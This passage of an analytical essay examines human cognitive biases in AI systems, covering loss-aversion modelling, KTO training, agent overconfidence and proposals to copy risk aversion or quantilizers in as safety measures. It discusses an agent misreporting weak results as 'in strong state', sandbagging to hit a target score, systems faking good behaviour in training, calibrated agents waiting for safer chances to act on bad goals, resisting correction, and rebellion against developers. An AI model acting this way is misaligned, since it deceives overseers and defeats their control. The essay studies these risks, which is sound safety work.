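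The experiments do not resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because the researchers chose the simulated people's goals and biases themselves. Chan and colleagues say they used simulations partly because nobody can look up a real person's true goals to check the answer.

### Having a bias and having a model of one

An assistant needs a model of loss aversion to predict that the woman will decline, but it does not need to be loss-averse. A doctor who does not fear needles can still expect a patient to fear them. An assistant that has the bias without the model would decline for this woman and also for her neighbour, who weights losses only 1.5 times as heavily as gains and values the bet at +12.5. Developers can therefore remove a bias from a system's own choices without removing its knowledge of the bias in other people.

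Current language models seem to have only part of that knowledge. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 with a large collection of human decisions. Whether the models were simulating people or predicting their choices, their answers were closer to expected value theory, which would have the woman accept the bet, than to what people chose. When the models inferred things about people from their decisions, their inferences correlated highly with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others act rationally. The models had apparently learned more about how people expect one another to behave than about how they actually behave. An assistant with this flaw might see the woman decline and conclude that she thinks the odds are poor.

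Later work does not show that models consistently lean towards expected value. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two OpenAI models predicted people's choices between lotteries from their age, gender, education and income. Both predicted more caution than people showed, though the reasoning model o1-mini came closer than GPT-4o. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also reports systematic gaps between models and people in risky choices, and advises against relying on simulated people for important product decisions. The prediction error may depend on the type of gamble and on what the prompt reveals about the person, so a correction that improves predictions in one setting could worsen them in another.

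It may help to calculate explicitly which aims would best explain an agent's actions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combined this calculation with language models, and the combination was more accurate than the models reasoning step by step on their own. Developers could in principle add a weight for losses to the calculation and estimate that weight separately for each user.

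The assistant's own attitude to risk can also affect the decision. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found Claude more willing to take risks and the GPT and Gemini models more cautious. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites evidence that models discount future rewards more steeply than people do. If the woman gives no instructions, which company's assistant she uses may determine whether she takes the bet.

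### A value function borrowed from psychology

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, builds a model of human valuation into training itself. Most preference training uses pairs of answers, but KTO needs only a label that marks each answer as good or bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and gave each answer a value:

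value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since this stage of training began, and z₀ is the reference point, a measure of how much the model has changed overall. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly it flattens. Training raises these values, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. λ_D and λ_U set how much gains and losses count, so making λ_U larger would reproduce loss aversion.

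However, the two weights are equal by default. After allowing for different numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving gains between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of losses. When they gave losses double weight in one experiment, the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They suggest that giving losses more weight might suit tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad answers matters most.

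Other parts of the borrowed function did help. The same model scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0% after a standard method that uses pairs. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut the reasoning score to 6.1%. The curve's benefit may have more to do with bad data than with human psychology. The curve is steepest near the reference point and almost flat far from it, so when β(r − z₀) reaches 5 or −5, an example has only about 3% of its maximum influence. Examples that are very hard for the model, some of which are mislabeled, therefore have little effect on training.

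The method is still in use, for example in *MR-Align* (2025), which applies it to make reasoning models more factual. But the method describes how people value a model's answers. It does not teach the model how a user feels about losing 50.

### Systems that understand their users' biases

In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) propose a wider research programme for systems that "model, understand and possibly replicate" human biases. They select 20 biases and sort them by the stage at which they act, from receiving information to remembering it and making decisions. They want researchers to study whether people show the same biases towards machines as towards each other, whether algorithms can benefit from human shortcuts, and how to model biases mathematically. As an example of a useful shortcut, they cite a spam filter that used two human biases and outperformed other methods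 when its training data were scarce and skewed.

The proposal is more a list of questions than a design, and some of the questions treat disputed biases as errors. Gulati and colleagues ask whether AI could counterbalance people's aversion to risk and help reduce their preference for immediate rewards. For the bet, this would mean nudging the woman towards accepting. They want to move "from manipulation to collaboration", but they also ask whether systems could learn to place decoys effectively or frame explanations so that people trust them more. A system that can predict which wording will make her accept a good bet can also use that knowledge to persuade her to take one that is bad for her.

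### The charge of paternalism

An assistant that accepts the bet for her own good could be accused of paternalism. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines paternalism as unjustified when someone misjudges another person's goals and values and so departs from what that person would choose. Some people object even to much milder influence. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to sway them, and some asked that it "leave the decision to the human".

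The problem can arise even in a system that tries to do exactly what its user wants. Suppose the assistant gives a probability q to the view that her loss aversion is an error. If that is right, accepting gains her 25, and if not, it costs her 6.25. An assistant that maximises her expected benefit will accept whenever

25q > 6.25(1 − q), which means q > 20%

It would then overrule her even if it thought there was a 75% chance that she meant what she chose. The calculation assumes that the two figures are on the same scale, which is debatable. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar general conclusion, that if a person is not fully rational, a system that only maximises her inferred goals does better by taking control from her than by leaving her alone. They add that their mathematics has no term for self-determination, so losing it does not count against taking control.

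Designers could add such a cost, or they could require the assistant to ask. When the stakes are high, a question is less trouble than a wrong guess, but asking about every small bet would be a nuisance. She could instead set a rule once, such as "take any fair-odds bet that risks less than 20 and gains on average". *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers users' motivations from what they do, suggests letting users edit the system's proposals before it acts on them. This protects people only if they read the proposals carefully. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that people who rely heavily on an assistant may follow its advice by default and gradually lose control over the direction of their lives.

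An assistant that took every instruction literally would still have to interpret what people want. When the impatient woman asks for 100 on day 30, it has to choose between that request and her earlier plan. It matters most that she can see how the assistant interpreted her and reverse it. This favours an assistant that declines the bet unless she has said otherwise, shows her the average gain of 25 together with the even chance of losing 50, and accepts next time if she changes her mind.

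## The argument that removing human biases makes AI safer

The case for removing biases is easiest to make where people agree on the standard, as they do for overconfidence. It has four steps.

1. Biased judgment causes harm.
2. Developers can free a machine of biases more easily than people can free themselves.
3. A less biased system judges risks, evidence and its own limits better.
4. Such a system is therefore safer.

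For some biases, the evidence for the first three steps is fairly good. The conclusion has weaker support because it also depends on the system's goals.

### An early version

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a proposal for building benevolent machines, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that self-serving beliefs evolved in people for reasons that need not apply to a machine. He imagined four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and correctly says that she would do as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve, but sincerely and wrongly believes that he would do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about her ability.

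Nobody has a reason to support a candidate who wants the perks, and a candidate who judges himself accurately has nothing special to promise. A liar may be caught, because people evolved to detect lies. A candidate who overrates himself can make grand promises sincerely, so natural selection would favour people like him.

Yudkowsky thought that a machine that did not evolve for tribal politics would hold beliefs as likely to favour a random tadpole as to favour itself. To recreate the human bias, developers would have to evolve the system under three conditions: it competes and cooperates with others, it can lie, and it shows outward signs of its beliefs that are hard to fake, as human faces do. He also saw selfish goals as something evolution added to minds, so a designer could leave them out.

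Yudkowsky was writing about a system whose goals programmers would design. A language model instead learns from text by people who inherited self-serving biases, so it can pick up self-serving arguments by imitation. Preference training also meets some of his conditions for self-deception to evolve, because answers compete for raters' approval and a false answer can win. Hard-to-fake signs of sincerity are mostly missing, since a model can write confident text whatever its internal estimate. Developers might supply such signs by training models against monitors that read internal activity. These monitors might catch a model that lied about its work but could pass one that sincerely overrated it.

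The evidence on whether models favour themselves is mixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models judge patches, which are proposed corrections to code. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches estimates 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' reports of failures. Only 0.5% concerned a system that judged its own output too favourably, compared with 3.6% for unwarranted confidence in general. These are shares of complaints, though, and users may not notice every inflated self-assessment.

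### Bail decisions

The best-known evidence that a machine can improve on flawed human judgment comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to jail a defendant until trial based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases in New York City to make that prediction. Judges had released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% missed their court date and 62.7% were rearrested.

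Comparing the algorithm with the judges is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if free. The researchers relied on some judges being stricter than others. Suppose two judges see similar cases, and the lenient one releases 90 of 100 defendants while the strict one releases 80. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80. Court records show how those 80 behaved, so the researchers can compare them with the 80 the strict judge released.

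Stricter judges seemed to choose their extra detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than jailing only the next-riskiest people. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have reduced crime by 75.8% more with the same number in jail, or achieved the same reduction while jailing 48.2% as many people.

One objection is that judges may have other aims. Releasing a risky defendant because the defendant is the only carer for two small children is not necessarily a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, but they could not measure everything a judge might reasonably care about.

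The results also come from simulations, whereas real courts usually give an algorithm's output to a judge who can overrule it. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, Albright points out that algorithms can influence people through recommendations as well as predictions. According to the same article, a judge can discover a mistaken release but not a mistaken detention. This may push judges towards harshness even when the algorithm's prediction is accurate.

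The study is good evidence that poor judgment causes harm, but weaker evidence for removing cognitive biases from language models. The algorithm learned from what defendants did, whereas a language model learns largely from what people wrote and approved. The judges' mistakes may also have been mostly noise rather than bias.

### Consistent rules

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) argues that unwanted variation in professional judgment is a serious problem in its own right. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, cites the book in a later co-written paper on criminal justice. According to that paper, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge's decisions vary from day to day.

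The book argues for rules because a rule gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. A rule can therefore be more accurate than people even if it is more biased, as long as its bias adds less error than their inconsistency does. But a biased rule repeats its error in every courtroom that uses it, so a defendant cannot get a different result by going before another judge.

A language model is not automatically consistent in this way. Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2024), in *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making*, repeatedly gave three models identical prompts at ordinary chatbot settings. On some questions, GPT-4o switched between statistical reasoning and intuition. Llama 3.1 sometimes gave one answer and then argued for the other. Always choosing the most probable answer would remove most of this variation, but small changes in the prompt's wording could still change the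 answer.

### Agents that overestimate themselves

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Someone who gives an agent a task needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines good confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed. Judging single steps would not work as well, because several next steps may all be reasonable.

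Kaddour's team measured this on 100 difficult programming tasks. They asked for estimates during the work and again after a fresh copy of the model had reviewed the finished patch.

| Model | True success rate | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
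| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting failure. Reviewers then became confident again when they saw a plausible patch.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the model was no better at telling them apart, and lowering the estimates would not help a manager decide which patches to check. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, which is more useful, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

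Removing overconfidence can nevertheless improve decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models nine programming contracts, one at a time. A model earned $1 for each contract it accepted and completed, lost $1 for each it accepted and failed, and saw the result before the next offer. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

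Every model overestimated its chances of success, and GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Given their own estimates, all the models chose roughly as expected utility theory recommends, so their poor decisions came mainly from the estimates. This supports the claim that a less biased system makes better decisions, at least when it bears the cost of failure and can tell some hard tasks from easy ones. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show whether the models are more overconfident than people.

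Machines seem easier to correct than people. Many graduate students still made the Linda error after several statistics courses, whereas inexpensive fine-tuning nearly removed extrapolation bias from Gao's model on artificial data. These are different biases, but developers can also copy a corrected model at almost no cost, while each student has to learn separately.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) found something similar when it tested how sure models had to be before they acted on a prediction instead of passing the decision to a person. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of two Qwen3.5 models by 25. When models reasoned for longer and were told how bad each kind of mistake would be, their decisions came close to the best possible. Fine-tuning improved the decisions further, including in new domains. However, the tests covered only predictions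 with two possible outcomes, where it was known how bad each mistake would be, and an agent at work seldom has that information.

### Sticking with a failing plan

An agent that refuses to abandon a bad plan can keep wasting money or doing damage long after the evidence shows that the plan is failing. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this tendency, called escalation of commitment. The model played an executive who had invested $10 million in one of two company divisions and later had to divide another $20 million between them.

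The model gave the chosen division $14.41 million on average when it had done well and $4.65 million when it had done badly. In the original experiment, people invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model did the reverse, giving a failing division slightly more ($5.18 million) when a predecessor had chosen it.

The result changed in other settings. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. The paper's figures for these trials are inconsistent. It reports that one division received an average share of 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, which would make about 0.73 overall, but it gives the overall average as 0.487.

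In another test, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the executive in the prompt was also going through a divorce and owned stock options tied to the division. These details gave the character a selfish reason to support it, and the model may simply have written what such a person would do. All this evidence comes from one model and invented cases.

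*ResearchGym* (2026) gives examples from longer tasks, in which agents tried to improve machine-learning methods. One agent described its program as "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the existing method scored 3,395. Agents tended to choose an approach early and treat later steps as confirmation. They blamed poor results on the settings or too little training time, and so spent hours tuning something that did not work. This looks much like human self-justification, but these are observations from transcripts. Showing that an agent protects its own plan would require giving the same failing plan to other agents as someone else's work and checking whether they gave up sooner.

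### Better judgment in the service of a bad goal

The main objection to the argument is that better judgment serves whatever goal a system has. A burglar who can tell which houses have alarms is more dangerous than one who guesses. Suppose a harmful act is worth +10 to an agent if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. If the agent puts the chance of success at p, it expects

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

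and acts whenever p is above 50%. The table shows what happens when its estimate is wrong and when it is right.

| True chance of success | Miscalibrated agent | Calibrated agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Believes 60%, expects +2 and acts | Expects −6 and refrains |
| 60% | Believes 20%, expects −6 and refrains | Expects +2 and acts |

The agent's goal is equally bad in all four cases, but calibration prevents the harmful act in the first row and causes it in the second.

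Current agents mostly overestimate their chances, as in the first row, so better-calibrated agents would skip many attempts that were likely to fail. But failed attempts are how people discover that a system has a bad goal. Suppose an agent often gets opportunities with a 20% chance of success and occasionally one with a 60% chance, and any failure exposes it. An overconfident agent tries the first opportunity, which usually has an 80% chance of exposing it. A calibrated agent waits for a 60% opportunity, which makes it three times as likely to succeed as it would be with a 20% one.

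Barkan and colleagues similarly think that poor self-knowledge in real systems currently limits several risks, including agents that evade oversight or acquire resources, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly. One of their examples is sandbagging, in which a system deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model aims for 50 correct answers out of 100 and estimates that it can answer 80, so it deliberately fails 30 of those. If it can answer only 60 of the 80, it will get about 38 right. Testers might notice such a large miss, but a model with accurate estimates of its ability could hit the target exactly.

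In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless their designers take care to prevent it. He also expected sufficiently advanced systems to improve themselves and turn their goals into consistent utility functions. If he is right, developers cannot count on a bias to restrain a system for long, because the system may remove it.

### Three meanings of "safer"

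If "safer" means making fewer honest mistakes, the argument for removing biases is strong. It is strongest where people agree on the goal and can check the results, as in the programming contracts. It is weaker where a correction lowers a system's confidence in all its answers without making it better at detecting its mistakes.

"Safer" can also mean harder to manipulate through wording. Saeedi and colleagues asked models whether they would support an experimental medicine that would "save 300 out of 800 patients" or one that would "kill 500 out of 800 patients". GPT-4o gave contradictory answers in 57% of cases, Gemma 2 in 74% and Llama 3.1 in 85%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the prompts told the models to answer as human participants, and a medicine that kills 500 people is worse than one that fails to save them. But someone who knows that a model's answer depends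 on wording can choose the wording that gets the answer they want.

Removing framing bias stops people from manipulating a model through wording, but only through the kinds of wording that developers have tested. It does not protect against false information. A model that gives the same verdict however a company words its trial results will still approve a dangerous medicine if the company invented the results.

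If "safer" means less likely to pursue bad goals, removing biases helps very little. The exception is a system with good goals whose biased reasoning leads it to behave badly. Yudkowsky's third candidate, for example, sincerely wants to serve the tribe but might seize power because he overrates his own ability. More accurate beliefs could stop him, but they would help the fourth candidate, who wants the perks and is already lying to get them.

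## The argument that some human biases should be kept as safeguards

If accurate judgment can make a system with bad goals more dangerous, some inaccuracy might make it less so. A few researchers have proposed copying human limitations into machines, to keep the machines under control or to make them work better. Much of the protection they hope for comes from caution, and a designer can make a system cautious without making it reason badly.

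### Artificial stupidity

Programmers sometimes make machines perform badly on purpose. They make chatbots in imitation contests commit typing mistakes so that they seem human, and they make enemies in video games miss their first shot so that the player notices the attack. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) apply this idea to safety. They call a system artificially stupid at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to match human ability. They want to keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, at or below the human level.

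Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose some limits on hardware, which would restrict how much the system can store, how fast it retrieves information and how much it can hold in working memory. They consider more than 10 GB of storage unsafe, because 10 GB is roughly enough for the text of the English Wikipedia. Even Qwen3-8B, a small language model, exceeds this limit, since its 8 billion parameters take up about 16 GB at two bytes each. They also recognise that hardware limits are not enough, because a better-designed mind could outthink a person with the same memory and speed.

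Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose barring an AI system from modifying itself and giving it 14 biases chosen from Wikipedia's list. One is the spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others are watching them. A system with this bias might behave as well when unobserved as it does under supervision. Trazzi and Yampolskiy did not test any of the biases, and they warn that some could cause irrational behaviour.

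Several of the 14 biases would help only if the system were already well disposed toward people. For example, Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect confirmation bias to strengthen a system's belief that it should help people. But if a system started with the opposite belief, the bias would strengthen that belief instead.

### Biases that improve performance

Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, want to copy human biases for different reasons: simple rules can learn from less data, decide faster and be easier to explain. Their main reason is accuracy, for which they rely on Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument about scarce data. They add that simple rules can adapt faster when the future differs from the past. They cite a simple rule based on recent data that predicted flu better than Google Flu Trends, which used 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. They expect complex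 methods to do better in stable settings such as chess.

They also want developers to choose training data for ethical reasons, such as by training self-driving cars only on data from considerate drivers. Such data is biased in the statistical sense, because it does not represent all drivers, but choosing it involves no error of reasoning.

The closest example of a bias that acts as a safeguard may be how people play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse unfair offers, even though accepting 1 out of 10 would leave them richer. A system that bargained for a user and accepted anything above zero would soon receive only the smallest offers. However, a willingness to refuse is an error only if the money from that one deal is all that matters.

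### What each bias might prevent

A system that prefers the status quo would be slow to seize control of a company or a power grid, but this helps only while the status quo is good. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect a related bias, conservatism, to make a system keep its initial values. If those values are wrong, the system may resist correction or a shutdown because either would be a change. Developers would probably have to add a preference for the status quo, since the 20 models Malberg tested leaned towards change on average.

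Reluctance to act could stop a system from deleting files, sending money or attacking a network, and several chatbots already show more of it than people do. But this protection depends on the harm requiring an action. If a message reads "The payment will go out at noon unless you cancel it", a system reluctant to act lets the payment go out. Anyone who can set the default can use this bias to cause harm.

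Giving AI systems short horizons would remove one motive for deceit. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, discusses systems that fake good behaviour in training to pursue other aims later. Such a system needs to understand its situation and have a long-term goal. One that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from months of pretence, but it also ignores any punishment that comes after that hour, so it could be especially dangerous if it had a chance to do harm immediately.

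Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, as a safeguard. They think it would keep a system from successfully planning a takeover. This seems doubtful, because people with this bias still finish many projects, only later than planned, and the error makes them more willing to start.

Insensitivity to very large numbers might reduce an AI system's ambition. People often react to a disaster with 200,000 victims much as they do to one with 2,000. A system that valued its own gains this way would value controlling a million computers little more than controlling a thousand. A designer would want this effect, but would not want the system to judge harm the same way, because it would then treat endangering a million people as little worse than endangering a thousand.

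Risk aversion is the most promising candidate for a bias worth keeping. The research organisation Forethought suggests that it is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, warns in its report series *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that systems with reckless attitudes to risk may pose significant threats, whether those attitudes come from reckless users or from poor design.

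### A sure 10 or a chance of 1,000

Suppose a system can take a sure 10 or gamble on a 5% chance of 1,000. The gamble is worth 50 on average, so a system that maximises the expected amount gambles. A second system starts with nothing and values any total at its square root. It values the sure option at √10, or about 3.16, and the gamble at 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.58, so it takes the sure 10.

The second system gives up 40 on average, but its caution is a preference rather than a bias. It makes no mistake by the standard of expected utility, because each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before, and it makes the same choice however the options are described.

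Human caution is less dependable because, as in the money problems, people who avoid risk over gains often seek it over losses. Suppose a third system copies this habit by valuing each gain at its square root and each loss at minus its square root. It also takes the sure 10. Now someone gives it 1,000 and makes it choose between losing 990 for certain and a gamble that loses the whole 1,000 with a probability of 95% and nothing otherwise. The final payoffs are the same as before, but the values are now

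sure loss: −√990 ≈ −31.5

gamble: 0.95 × −√1,000 ≈ −30.0

The third system gambles. Weighting losses 2.25 times as heavily would multiply both figures by the same amount, so the choice would not change. Someone could switch off the copied caution just by rewording the question.

People can also be incautious about long shots. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, 72% of participants preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 to a sure 5. An attempt to seize power with a small chance of success and an enormous prize is a similar gamble, so an AI that faithfully copied human attitudes to risk might be more willing to try it.

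The square root has weaknesses of its own. If the second system already owns 100, the sure option is worth √110, or about 10.49, and the gamble is worth 0.05 × √1,100 + 0.95 × √100, or about 11.16. It now gambles. Even with nothing to its name, it would gamble for any prize above 4,000. Forethought therefore recommends a different function, called constant absolute risk aversion:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

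Here w is the system's wealth and α sets how cautious the system is. With α at 0.01 and no initial wealth, the sure 10 is worth about 0.095. The gamble is worth at most 0.05, however large the prize, because u never exceeds 1. The system therefore takes the sure 10, and would do so whatever its existing wealth.

| How the system values outcomes | Original choice | Same payoffs described as losses | System already owns 100 | Prize raised to 10,000 |
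| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected amount | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |
| Square root of its total | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Gambles | Gambles |
| Square root of each gain or loss, as in the human pattern | Takes 10 | Gambles | Takes 10 | Gambles |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 |

### Lost usefulness

One objection to all these safeguards is that they would make a system worse at its work. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a system with the limits they propose might not be generally intelligent. Copied biases would also affect tasks that need no safeguard. For example, a system with confirmation bias would defend a wrong diagnosis as readily as its belief that it should help people.

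Caution about the system's own resources is easier to confine, because developers can keep the system's beliefs separate from its decision rule. The caution then changes the system's choices and can leave its estimates accurate. Forethought proposes paying AI systems for their work in a way that leads them to take suitable risks with their users' money. Similarly, hedge fund traders may be careful with their own savings but earn bonuses for bolder trades with the fund's money.

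The first results suggest that training a model to be risk-averse need not reduce its general ability. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters this way. Each model's average score on a test of general knowledge stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its score before this training. But a knowledge test is weak evidence of how well a model does work that involves risk, such as research on an idea that will probably fail.

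### Harm from doing nothing

Suppose a system controls the gates of a dam, and there is a 10% chance of a flood that would do 1,000 units of damage. Opening the gates now would prevent the flood but would certainly do 30 units of damage. The expected damage is 100 units with the gates shut and 30 with them open, so the system should open them. But if the system counts harm from its own actions five times as heavily as other harm, opening the gates counts as 150 units, and it leaves them shut.

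Consistent risk aversion can cause the same problem. Forethought imagines a system with α at 0.01 that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Its utility function levels off at 1 for gains but falls ever more steeply for losses. The utility of 2,000 red paperclips is about −485 million, so a one-in-100-million chance of them lowers expected utility by about 4.9, more than any gain could raise it.

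A system that cared only about human welfare and had this attitude might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk. Forethought adds that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. It says developers should therefore not combine this kind of caution with the goal of maximising welfare, but should aim for a system that follows instructions within set limits, where causing a catastrophe would seriously breach those instructions. This is reasonable, but it relies on training the right goal, and the caution is supposed to help when that training fails.

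Developers can reduce the problem by making "ask a person" the cautious option. The dam's controller could call an engineer when its confidence is low. This works only when someone is available and there is time, so the controller still needs a sensible rule for emergencies.

### Whether a system would remove its own biases

Another problem, which Omohundro raised, is that a self-improving system may remove the biases copied into it. Suppose such a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. A system that noticed this would have a reason to repair its preferences. The third system in the table has a similar reason to change, because rewording alone reverses its choices.

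Trazzi and Yampolskiy would forbid the system from rewriting its own code, or would encrypt the code to make changes harder. They expect that a system no smarter than a human could not persuade people to change it. But con artists of ordinary intelligence persuade people to do many unwise things. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a ban on self-improvement could be very hard to enforce and might conflict with corrigibility, a system's openness to correction by people.

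Omohundro's own paper contains a better reply. He also expected systems to protect their utility functions, because a system whose utility function had changed would no longer pursue its original goals. By this reasoning, a self-improving system would remove a copied bias but keep a cautious utility function.

Forethought argues along the same lines that constant absolute risk aversion is stable. It satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so no series of trades like the swaps above can drain a system that follows it. It also remains consistent when bets are repeated. With α at 0.01, a coin toss for $100 is worth as much to the system as a sure $38, and 100 independent tosses are worth as much as a sure $3,800. The system therefore avoids the conflict faced by the woman who would decline one favourable bet but accept a package of 100.

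Its choices can still look foolish. It would take a sure $4,000 over the 100 tosses, even though they pay $5,000 on average and have less than a 2% chance of paying under $4,000. A language model trained on human writing might abandon such a preference as unreasonable, even though it is consistent. Forethought also accepts that real systems can only approximate the function, and an approximation may contain inconsistencies that the exact version lacks.

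### Satisficing and quantilizers

Designers can also limit how hard a system pursues its goal. One way is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. Suppose a system accepts any option with an expected value of at least 8, and it can choose between a sure 10 and a gamble with an expected value of 50. Both pass. The rule lets the system stop searching early but does not steer it away from an extreme plan that meets the threshold.

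Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) offers a more exact limit. A quantilizer needs a number q between 0 and 1 and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some behaviour that designers consider fairly safe, such as what people would do. It then chooses an action in three steps.

1. It ranks the possible actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps the best-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the base distribution.
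3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose 90% of people would take the sure 10 and 10% would gamble. With q at 0.5 and actions ranked by expected amount, the quantilizer keeps all of the gambling and enough of the sure option to make up half the distribution. It therefore gambles 20% of the time. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, which leads to a general guarantee:

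expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

Suppose people would choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and the highest-scoring plan is disastrous. A maximiser always picks it. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it chooses the disastrous one 1% of the time. A system that imitated people would choose it 0.1% of the time. A smaller q makes the quantilizer more effective but also more likely to choose the disastrous plan.

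The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates over many decisions. A 1% chance of disaster in each of 100 independent decisions gives about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The base distribution must also be safe. In this design, ordinary human behaviour is the safeguard, so the system can benefit from people's restraint even if nobody has identified which habits produce it.

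In a reply to a reader of its newsletter, Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Drawing ten plans from a model that imitates people and keeping the best one approximates a quantilizer, because it makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it would be in a single draw, but it takes ten times the computation.

### Training caution directly

Forethought's own proposal combines risk aversion with payment. Suppose a system has bad goals and thinks it has a 50% chance of successfully rebelling against its developers, who offer it x dollars to cooperate. It believes there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. If it gets nothing when either hope fails, and α is 0.01, it cooperates whenever

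0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, which means x > 100 × ln 51, or about $393

Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. If the system's utility rose in proportion to its resources, the developers would have to offer about 98% of everything it could gain from a successful rebellion. The scheme fails if the system thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay, so it offers little protection against a system powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning.

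Too much caution is also dangerous. Suppose the system could instead steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α at 0.01, it prefers the offer of just over $393. Raising α to 0.1 makes it more cautious, but it then steals, because the theft is worth 0.63 to it and the offer only 0.51. Training therefore has to produce roughly the right amount of caution.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to do this with a written character description that included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of each model answered with the description in its prompt, and another learned to give similar answers without it. The trained copies of Google's two Gemma models came close to the prompted ones, while those of the two Qwen models improved much less.

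The researchers then changed the format of the test, for instance by hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on the original format. With Gemma, direct training worked at least as well.

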